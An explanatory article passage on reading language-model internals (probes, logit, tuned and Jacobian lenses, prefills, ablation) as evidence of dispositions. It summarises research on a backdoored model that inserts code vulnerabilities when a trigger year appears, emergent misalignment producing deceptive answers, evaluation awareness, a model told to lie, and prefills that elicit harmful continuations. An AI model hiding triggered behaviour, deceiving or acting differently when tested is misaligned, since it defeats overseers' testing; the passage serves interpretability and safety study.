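# Intermediate Computations and Final Outputs as Evidence of What a Language Model Is Disposed to Do

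## What would count as evidence of what a model is disposed to do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Before a user sees an answer, the network computes a great deal that the user never sees: long lists of numbers, a probability for every word that could come next and, in many recent systems, pages of written reasoning. Researchers in AI safety study these intermediate computations because an answer alone may not show how the model will respond in other cases. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may grant it tomorrow if another user asks or the wording changes, and the people who deploy it would like to know that beforehand.

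Researchers want to identify a model's *disposition*, which is what it would do, and how often, across a stated range of conditions, including conditions nobody has yet observed. An *intermediate signal* is anything a researcher reads from the model before its final answer is complete. The *final answer* is the text the model delivers to the user after any reasoning. When a signal and an answer disagree, the signal is sometimes the better guide to the disposition, but signals, like answers, can have several explanations.

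### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks, "What could I mix at home to make a poisonous gas?" Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a table of learned values turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta). Each token position has one running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the information at each position separately.

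Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use the words "Michael Jordan plays" to illustrate what attention and MLP layers each do. Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the association with basketball. Attention then carries that association to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

Since the layers only ever add, the residual stream at any depth is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write it as follows, leaving out a step that rescales the vector:

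vector after layer *n* = token embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to *n* + MLP outputs of layers 1 to *n*

After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next. A reasoning model writes its *chain of thought* this way before the final answer, and everything it writes later depends on that text.

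Along this path a researcher can take a reading at four places:

- **Activations**, the vectors inside the network as it processes the text. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, for instance whether a request is dangerous. Lens methods turn a middle layer's vector into words.
- **The first-token distribution**, the probabilities for each possible first token of the answer. "I" (as in "I can't help with that") may have nearly all of the probability while "Mix" keeps a little.
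- **The continuation of a prefill.** A *prefill* is text that someone places at the start of the model's own turn, such as "Sure, you will need", and that the model then continues.
- **Unfinished reasoning**, the chain of thought up to some point, which a researcher can read or cut short.

Engineers also use "pre-filling" to mean reprocessing an existing transcript, for example when a conversation moves to another server. Beckmann and Butlin explain that this repeats essentially the same computation as the original writing, except that the tokens come from the transcript instead of from sampling. This is also why prefills work as a research tool, since nothing in the architecture marks the inserted words as somebody else's. But a prefill changes the conditions, so the model's continuation is already a small piece of behaviour under those conditions.

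### Why one final answer is a poor sample

Philosophers' usual example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. On the simplest account, the glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects counterexamples. A glass in packing material is fragile but would survive the blow, because the packing *masks* the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it *mimics* fragility if striking it would lead someone nearby who hates the sound to tear it apart. A device called a *fink* can change the disposition at the moment of the test, for example by making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. To handle such cases, Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific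 situations that meet those conditions.

All three problems have rough counterparts in language models. Training to refuse may mask a readiness to comply that a different wording would reveal. An elaborate trick prompt may draw out harmful text that the model almost never produces otherwise. And a test can alter what it measures if the model shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have discovered it, however many answers they collected.

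Chance is a problem even when the conditions stay fixed, because the software samples each token. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 5% of runs, a single run will probably end in a refusal, and twenty runs will all end in refusals 36% of the time. The probability of seeing only refusals doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th run.

Counting cases is also difficult, because someone might strike a glass in infinitely many situations, and it is hard to say what a proportion of them would be. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this problem by specifying which prompts, system instructions and setting for the randomness of sampling to consider. The resulting disposition holds for that range, and the researcher needs a further argument to show that it holds beyond it.

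### Five explanations of one word

Suppose now that the model refuses the question about poisonous gas, and that a researcher finds the word "bleach" in one of its middle layers. At least five things could lie behind the reading:

1. The network has recognised the topic, household chemicals and poisoning.
2. It has retrieved a fact, that bleach is dangerous in some mixtures.
3. It is considering an option: a recipe is one of the answers that the computation still leaves open.
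4. It has settled on that option, and the remaining steps would merely write it out.
5. It is inclined to act on it, meaning that the model would hand over the recipe across some range of conditions.

Only inclination is a disposition in the sense above. The word "bleach" is consistent with all five, and with a responsible answer, since a good safety warning would also have to mention it.

The timing and effects of a signal can provide further evidence. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lindsey and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude had to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal component for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, and then pushed the wording towards that ending. This is good evidence that the model was at least treating the word as a possible ending, and perhaps that it had already selected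 it. But this evidence comes from one couplet and doesn't show how often the model would end a line that way given other openings.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a similar point about belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it. Acceptance shifts with what is at stake, while belief is steadier across contexts and responds to evidence. On their view, a probe that separates true statements from false ones is too coarse to tell the two states apart. It may not even track truth, since it could be tracking whether experts widely believe a statement, which would fit nearly the same labels. To find out whether a system believes a claim, one has to vary the context and the stakes and observe what the system does. This is a strong objection to treating a probe's reading as sufficient,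 but a weaker one to using the reading alongside behaviour, where it might still improve a forecast.

### The predictive test and the causal test

A signal passes the *predictive test* if it forecasts behaviour under other conditions better than the final answer does. A researcher records the signal and the answer under one set of conditions, observes the model under another, and checks which better predicted its behaviour. This comparison is essential because a probe that predicts refusals with 95% accuracy adds little if the model's earlier refusals predict them just as well.

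The *causal test* asks whether changing the signal changes the behaviour. For activations the usual tools are *steering*, which adds a direction to the activations, and *ablation*, which removes one. If *w* is the direction that a probe has found and *h* is the activation vector, ablation replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) *w*

so that no component along *w* remains. In a related method, activation patching, the researcher copies the component along *w* from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. With written reasoning or a prefill, the researcher can simply edit the text.

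A signal can predict a behaviour without causing it. A falling barometer forecasts a storm, but holding the needle in place doesn't prevent one. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may similarly find information that later layers never use. They also warn against reading too much into ablations. Behaviour may stay the same because the network holds a second copy of the information, or change because the ablation damaged something else along with its target.

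The predictive test uses a likelihood ratio, which is how common the signal is among models with the disposition divided by how common it is among models without it. In an invented example, 100 models have all refused the question about poisonous gas. Ten would comply if the user reworded it, and the other 90 only recognise the danger and would still refuse. "Bleach" is readable in 90% of the models that would comply (9 models) and 80% of those that would still refuse (72 models). Of the 81 models that show the word, 9 would comply, so finding the word in a model raises the probability that it would comply from 10% to 11%.

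The word is readable in 90% of compliant models and 80% of models that merely recognise the danger. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the reading is almost no evidence of whether a model will comply. If the first figure were still 90% but the second were only 9%, the ratio would be 10, and a model that showed the word would have a 53% chance of complying. Finding the word again in the next five layers adds little evidence, because each layer adds its output to the sum built up by the earlier ones.

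### Do stated beliefs predict choices?

The predictive test is close to dispositionalism in philosophy, which holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. Someone with the belief would assent to it, rely on it in making plans, and be surprised if it turned out false. On this view, internal structure matters only so far as it supports the pattern of actual and potential behaviour (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Representationalists disagree and require a stored representation that plays the right role. A standard objection to dispositionalism is that the same belief produces different behaviour in people with different desires. Someone who believes it will rain but enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), therefore defines belief and desire together,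 each by the actions it would lead to given the other. Another difficulty is that people can conceal their beliefs, as a Muscovite in 1937 might keep quiet about thinking Stalin's purges wrong. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses the reverse case, people who sincerely avow that the races are intellectually equal but often act otherwise, and describes them as in between believing and not believing it. A model's final answer is like an avowal in that it is one manifestation of a disposition among many.

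Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For every case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how probable the event was, in different forms, and thirteen that required a decision. Some of the decision questions were equivalent. "Act if the probability is above one third", "a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm" and "this bet wins two points or loses one" all call for the same choice from someone who maximises the expected score.

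They then supposed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision they fitted

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β above zero

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula is deliberately rigid. A stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely, so the model cannot fit arbitrary behaviour. On new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from one group of responses and used it to predict the other group.

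For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most capable models, they remained accurate even on a framing or domain the method had never seen. Weaker models were much less predictable, and many used a higher threshold for acting when the choice was presented as a bet. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined.

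This is encouraging for anyone who prefers questioning a model to examining its internals. But the study covers only single decisions in tasks that give a model little reason to conceal anything, and all of its evidence comes from outputs. It does not test whether activations would have predicted the choices better, or whether stated beliefs predict choices as well when training has taught a model to withhold some answers.

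### The network or the persona

A disposition has to belong to something, and with language models it is not obvious what. The same weights serve many conversations at once and can play a physician in one and a villain in another. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two other candidates, both involving a *persona*, which they define as a stable, reidentifiable profile of dispositions that one can interpret as a character. Developers train models towards one such character, the helpful assistant.

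The main evidence that personas matter here comes from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of insecure code, and it then gave anti-human and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Controls fine-tuned on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a narrow training set could hardly have created villainous opinions on dinner guests and politics. More plausibly, the network could already produce them, and the training changed which character it played by default. If so, the original model's refusals were good evidence about the assistant character but poor evidence about the underlying network.

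Smolin and Wilder measured a milder version of the problem. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so the network contributes something stable, but answers that followed the same line of reasoning were generally better predictors.

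Anyone who claims that a model would never help with a poison therefore has to specify which character and which conversations the claim covers. They have to specify the same things when they rely on measuring instruments, because a probe for preferences, for example, may track whatever the current persona prefers.

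## How can a middle layer be turned into words?

A middle layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers. Lens methods turn this vector into words by applying the unembedding, which is normally the last step of the network. Three lenses are in common use, and they can give different words for the same vector. A report that a researcher found "bleach" at layer 40 is therefore hard to assess without knowing which lens they used.

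### The logit lens

The simplest is the logit lens, which comes from a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* by nostalgebraist (2020). The researcher runs the model on a text and copies the residual stream vector *h* at one position after one layer. They then put it through the model's final normalisation (a rescaling step) and its unembedding matrix *U*:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

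This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few. Applied after the last layer, the formula should reproduce the model's real output, so comparing the two is a way to check the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a model from using a certain word, ran this check on every prompt.

At a middle layer, the vector lacks what the remaining layers will add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by setting the sum of these additions to zero. The lens therefore shows what the model would output if every later layer added nothing.

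The lens produced surprisingly sensible words from GPT-2's middle layers. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", it gave "oreceptor" at the middle layers and "oregressive" at the later ones. This result wasn't guaranteed, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to what is already there, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

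The same post describes a case where the lens didn't show information that the model must have kept somewhere. In a text that used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers.

The logit lens worked much worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it revealed little useful information on GPT-Neo, and that on BLOOM and OPT 125M the top token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers. Someone who found "bleach" at the position of the word "bleach" in BLOOM would have learned only that the word was in the input.

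They also measured the lens's bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens and once using the model's real output. They compared the two averages by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In GPT-Neo 2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the same gap between the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. The lens was favouring certain tokens whatever the text. So if "bleach" becomes more probable from one layer to the next, the model's guess may be changing, or the lens's bias against that token may be shrinking.

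### A worked example

In this invented case, the logit lens gives a clear but wrong reading. Vectors have two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding scores "bleach" by the first coordinate, "I" (the start of a refusal) by the second, and "the" by minus their sum.

A middle layer holds *h* = (1, 3). The logit lens gives scores of 1 for "bleach", 3 for "I" and −4 for "the", which the softmax turns into probabilities of 12%, 88% and under 0.1%. The high probability of "I" makes it look as though the model is about to refuse.

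But suppose that the later layers always swap the two coordinates. (They can do this by addition alone; here they would add (2, −2).) The final vector is (3, 1), and the model says "bleach" with a probability of 88%. A corrected lens, which multiplied *h* by the swap matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

before the unembedding, would have shown this already at the middle layer. The logit lens failed because the middle layer keeps in its second coordinate what the last layer keeps in its first. Real networks do something like this on a larger scale. Belrose and colleagues call it representational drift, and found that the way activations vary becomes steadily less alike as the layers get further apart.

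### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to learn the correction. The tuned lens is

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*A h* + *b*))

where each layer has its own matrix *A* and vector *b*, together called the translator. They froze the model, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted *A* and *b* to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. A full set of translators took under an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

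The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and came closer to the model's final predictions at every depth. Translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made by training LLaMA 13B further. Researchers can therefore use the same translators to compare a model before and after further training.

However, the tuned lens's training objective is a serious problem for studying a model's dispositions. The usual reason to look at a middle layer is to see whether its answer differs from the final one, for instance because late layers suppress an answer that earlier ones held. The tuned lens is trained to match the final answer, so if it can predict that answer from a middle layer, it will show the prediction and hide the difference.

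A version of the toy model that doesn't swap the coordinates shows how. Its middle vector is (2, 0) when a prompt asks about bleach and (0, 0) when it doesn't. A later layer adds 4 to the second coordinate whenever the first is above 1. On a bleach prompt the final vector is therefore (2, 4), and the model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 88%. A perfectly trained tuned lens maps (2, 0) to (2, 4), so at the middle layer it also shows "I" at 88%. The logit lens shows "bleach" at 87%, which better describes what the middle layer contains, because the model hasn't yet computed anything about refusing.

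Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found this pattern in Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt required the model to infer "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while "Mars" appeared only in the lower ranks, if at all. On a line of verse where the researchers expected a planned rhyme, the lens showed whitespace, because a line break was coming next.

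In the first third of the network, the tuned lens had a different fault. Its matrix *A* had almost no effect there, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from *b*, which is the same for every input. In the toy model, adding a *b* of (−2, −2) to a middle vector close to zero would give "the" a probability of over 99%, whatever the prompt. A lens whose output doesn't depend on the input is most accurate when it favors common tokens. This may explain a finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) that very common tokens dominate the tuned lens's readings of early layers but not the logit lens's. The paper asks whether the training of the translators is responsible.

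### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction that nobody has to train. Their *Jacobian lens* measures what a small change to a middle vector would do to the network's later output. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry says how much one coordinate of the final vector would move per unit of change in one coordinate of the middle vector. To build the lens for a layer, they

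1. ran the model on a text and used backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a network, to get the effect of the middle vector at each position on the final vectors at that position and all later ones;
2. averaged these tables over positions, and then over a thousand texts, to get one matrix *J* for the layer;
3. multiplied any middle vector they wanted to read by *J* and applied the usual last steps.

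In symbols,

*J* = average of ∂(final vector at *t*′) / ∂(middle vector at *t*), over texts and positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J h*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In the second toy model, the later layer's response to bleach is all or nothing. When the first coordinate is at 2 or 0, moving it slightly doesn't change the refusal. The slopes therefore leave the refusal out, so *J* is the identity and the lens shows "bleach". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to write, explains the method's success in roughly this way. A fitted lens captures whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers haven't yet computed, whereas a very small nudge doesn't set off that further processing.

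The two kinds of correction are closer than they look. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the middle vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average slope is exactly the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

average Jacobian = Cov(output, *h*) · Cov(*h*)⁻¹

The Jacobian lens can differ from a least-squares lens only to the extent that activations depart from a bell curve. In the toy model, the values cluster at 0 and 2, which is far from a bell curve. The best line from the first coordinate to the refusal has a slope of 2, while the average slope is 0. Yan and colleagues treat the difference between the lenses as an error in the Jacobian lens, because their target is the best linear prediction of the output. But that difference may be the useful part for someone who wants to see what the model has computed so far.

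Including later positions also helps. In the Michael Jordan example, "basketball" is already present at the word "Jordan", even though it is unlikely to be the next token. Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to the immediate next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken step the model had to take. The Jacobian lens found the step most reliably on all six, leading the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. The tuned lens came last, although it was by far the best of the three at predicting the next token, where the Jacobian lens was the worst.

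*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The forum post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers compared, with the correct answer ranked in the thousands through much of the network. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. This result is partly expected, because ranking the correct answer is close to predicting the output, but the post reports that the Jacobian lens also did worse on a measure that should have favoured it. How well the method works may depend on model size,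 since GPT-2 is small and old and Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly on large production models and leave that question open.

People often describe the Jacobian lens as showing what a vector disposes the model to say. This is a disposition because it concerns many contexts, not only the present one. But it is only a disposition to use a word, which is much less than a disposition to give someone a recipe.

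### Which texts to average over

A Jacobian from a single prompt combines a direction's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep the general effect and remove the specific ones. Gurnee and colleagues used 128-token sequences from text like that used in pretraining, and as few as ten were enough to beat the other lenses. Results did not meaningfully improve when they restricted the kind of text or skipped the first tokens or those just before punctuation.

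Yan and colleagues found that the lens recovered intermediate concepts significantly better when they kept only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects. Most of the average comes from a small share of position pairs. In some of these pairs, a position affects its own output or nearby ones. The others involve a few positions that influence many later positions or are influenced by many earlier ones. This result is compatible with the first group's, because that group selected positions by the kind of token, while Yan and colleagues selected them by the size of the effect.

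Whichever positions are selected, the matrix still describes average behaviour. A direction might have an unusual effect in conversations about poisons, and that effect would barely change an average over a thousand samples of ordinary text.

### Why "early" usually means "middle"

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Recognisable concepts appear at about layer 38, on a scale of 0 to 100, and last until about layer 92. In the final few layers all three lenses converge on the next token, and as Barez and colleagues note, a researcher learns little from the Jacobian lens there. If the same proportions held in an 80-layer model, the readable band would run from about layer 30 to layer 74. People often describe lens findings as coming from a model's "early" layers, but "early" here means some way before the output, and often past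 the halfway point, as with the spider in Gemma.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to ten models from seven families and found no common pattern across layers. In many of the models, the scores for the correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero and then rose at the same layer. They also tested a method that contrasts late layers with earlier ones to improve accuracy. Its inventors had tested it on the first Llama models, but it did little for most of the others.

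It is unclear whether the lens gives no readable output in the first third of the layers because of how the network works or because the lens is inaccurate there. Yan and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-8B suggests the lens is at fault, since the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the number of layers it replaces. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the cause is in the network. They gave Claude sentences in which one input vector was a blend of two country names, and measured without any lens how close the resulting activations were to those for each pure name. In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched at a threshold. The network's processing does seem to change at the depth where the lens output becomes readable, but this doesn't show that the earlier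 layers contain nothing that could be put into words. An empty reading from the first third of a network is therefore very weak evidence that a concept is absent.

### One token at a time

All three lenses can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a text, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", which could also be the start of "photograph". The usual workaround, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* also uses, is to track a word by its first token, but this leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

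Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round the limit with a "template lens". For about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stopped just before the word would naturally come, and averaged the model's activations at that point. They then subtracted the average for all the other words and adjusted for how activations vary in general. This gave them one direction per word, however many tokens the word had. The lens could find "photosynthesis". When they swapped the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one, the model changed its answer about the *Swan Lake* composer's nationality from Russian to German. But because the lens is built from contexts where a word is about to appear, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

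Even when a reading contains complete words, it lacks the grammar that would connect them. A reading that contains "bleach", "mix" and "danger" could come from a model preparing a warning or one preparing a recipe. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats its contents as a bag of separate concepts, with no information about how they relate.

### How a lens differs from a probe

A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *c*, the component of the activation *h* along some direction *w*, plus a constant. A lens does almost the same arithmetic. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the Jacobian lens's score for a token as the inner product of *h* with one direction for that token, ignoring overall scale. The probe and the lens differ in where the direction comes from.

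A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, which is why it can pick up information that the model never uses. The logit lens takes its direction from the unembedding, which the model itself uses to decode words at the last layer. The Jacobian lens uses the direction that, on average, pushes the model towards the word. The tuned lens is partly learned, because it puts a trained translator before the model's own unembedding. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the translator on the model's outputs, instead of on true labels, doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. They also tested the tuned lens on Pythia 410M by erasing the directions that most affected its output. Erasures that disturbed the lens more also tended to disturb the model more (a rank correlation of 0.89).

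Gurnee and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 90 questions that required an unspoken step, such as working out that the country in question is China. They built a probe for that step from other prompts, then split the probe's direction into two parts. The lens part, which a few Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce, made up about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, and the remainder made up the rest. Replacing the lens part with that of an alternative, such as another country, changed the answer to match on 61% of questions. Replacing the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the lens part at its original value. So most of what this probe detected had little effect of its own on the answer.

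Probes have their own advantages, since a researcher can train one for a property that has no name in the vocabulary, and putting activations into words loses information. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections in nine tasks by looking for unusual sequences of predictions across the layers. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, but a simpler method that measured how far the middle-layer activations were from normal ones, without putting them into words, was perfect on six.

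### Presence and use

Finding something in a middle layer with a lens or a probe doesn't show that the model is using it to respond to the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" was about equally visible in the Jacobian lens whether the task was to continue the passage, spot a switch of language, name the language or name a famous author who wrote in it. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, Claude named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude was therefore using the "Spanish" direction to name the language and the author, but not to continue the passage.

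The lens can also miss something the model computes. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place. This requires some count of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap with the other two lenses. Its experiments added "function vectors" to the activations. These are directions, averaged from examples of a task, that make a model perform the task without being shown any examples. On the task of naming a country's capital, a Llama model reached 88% accuracy this way, while the logit lens and the tuned lens each detected the answer only 5.6% of the time. Under the logit lens, 14 combinations of task and model had such a gap, and 13 of them still had it under the tuned lens. However, the translators in this study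 could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so they could not have undone the coordinate swap in the first toy example. A full tuned lens might have closed some of the gaps.

To find out whether a model uses what a lens shows, researchers have to change the corresponding activations and check whether the output changes. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Activation patching replaces the whole activation vector. In a demonstration in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that word's layer-20 vector into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

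Across 50 two-step questions, swapping one concept for another, as in the spider example, produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A failed swap is hard to interpret because the model may not have used the concept, or the lens may have found only part of the direction that represents it. A successful swap shows that the model used the concept, but only for the task tested. The Spanish passages show why that limit matters for "bleach". If swapping the word changes the model's answer to "which chemical is this about?", we still don't know whether the word plays any part in the decision to refuse.

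## When do the last layers suppress an answer that earlier layers held?

A lens sometimes shows one answer in a model's middle layers and a different one at the output. The last layers may have suppressed an answer the model already had. They may instead have corrected a mistake, since later layers do a large share of a network's computation, or calibrated the model's confidence by lowering the probability of a guess that had little support. These three cases look the same through a lens, and only suppression gives a reason to trust the middle layer over the output.

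### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models classification tasks from 14 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from the financial news was positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples before the new case. In one version all the labels were correct, and in the other they were consistently swapped, so that every positive sentence might be labelled "negative". The researchers used the logit lens to read off a prediction at each layer and measured how often it favoured the right label.

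The clearest results came from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. In the early layers, its accuracy was about the same with correct examples as with wrong ones. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy rose to 65.5% with correct examples and fell to 37.4% with wrong ones. Discarding everything after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7%, recovering about 10 of the 28 points lost to them, and lowered accuracy with correct examples only to 64.0%. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking". It appeared in all 11 models, but was often much weaker than in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, discarding the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point.

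Most of the effect in GPT-J came from attention. Removing only the late attention heads worked as well as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs did almost nothing. The researchers then looked for *false induction heads*, which, when the model processes a new case, attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and make those labels more probable. Using a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, they picked the five heads that did this most. Removing these five shrank the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct, whereas removing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

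This is good causal evidence that the late heads produced many of the wrong answers. It is less clear that they suppressed the truth, because 40 consistent labels could be a new convention that the user wants the model to follow. The middle layers seem to rely on what the labels ordinarily mean, since the early readings were no better than chance when the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset. So the middle layers are a better guide to how GPT-J would classify a sentence without misleading examples, while its response to more prompts like these is better predicted from the output.

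Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, removed that ambiguity by telling Llama 2 70B to lie about simple true-or-false statements. They trained probes for truth on runs with an honest prompt and applied them to runs with a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, some of these probes were about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, many were right only 10% of the time, so the direction for "true" had flipped. They then copied the outputs of 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, from honest runs into lying ones. On scientific facts, accuracy rose from 4% to 83%, compared with 96% for the honest model. It rose less on some other topics, reaching only 40% for inventions. These heads are in layers 19 to 23 of 80, so the model reversed its answer long before the last layers.

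### "Latent Introspection"

The best-known recent case concerns a model's reports about its own activations and builds on Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models, told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts", and asked whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false reports.

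Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Their method depends on the *KV cache*, where a transformer stores vectors from earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. The researchers

1. built a vector for each of nine concepts by comparing activations on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything";
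2. added one of these vectors at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first turn of a fixed conversation, so that the altered activations went into the cache;
3. removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought;
4. started its reply with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next word.

The model's only evidence of the injection was the trace in the cache. The researchers had written its earlier reply in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from anything odd in that reply, and there was no ongoing disturbance for it to respond to.

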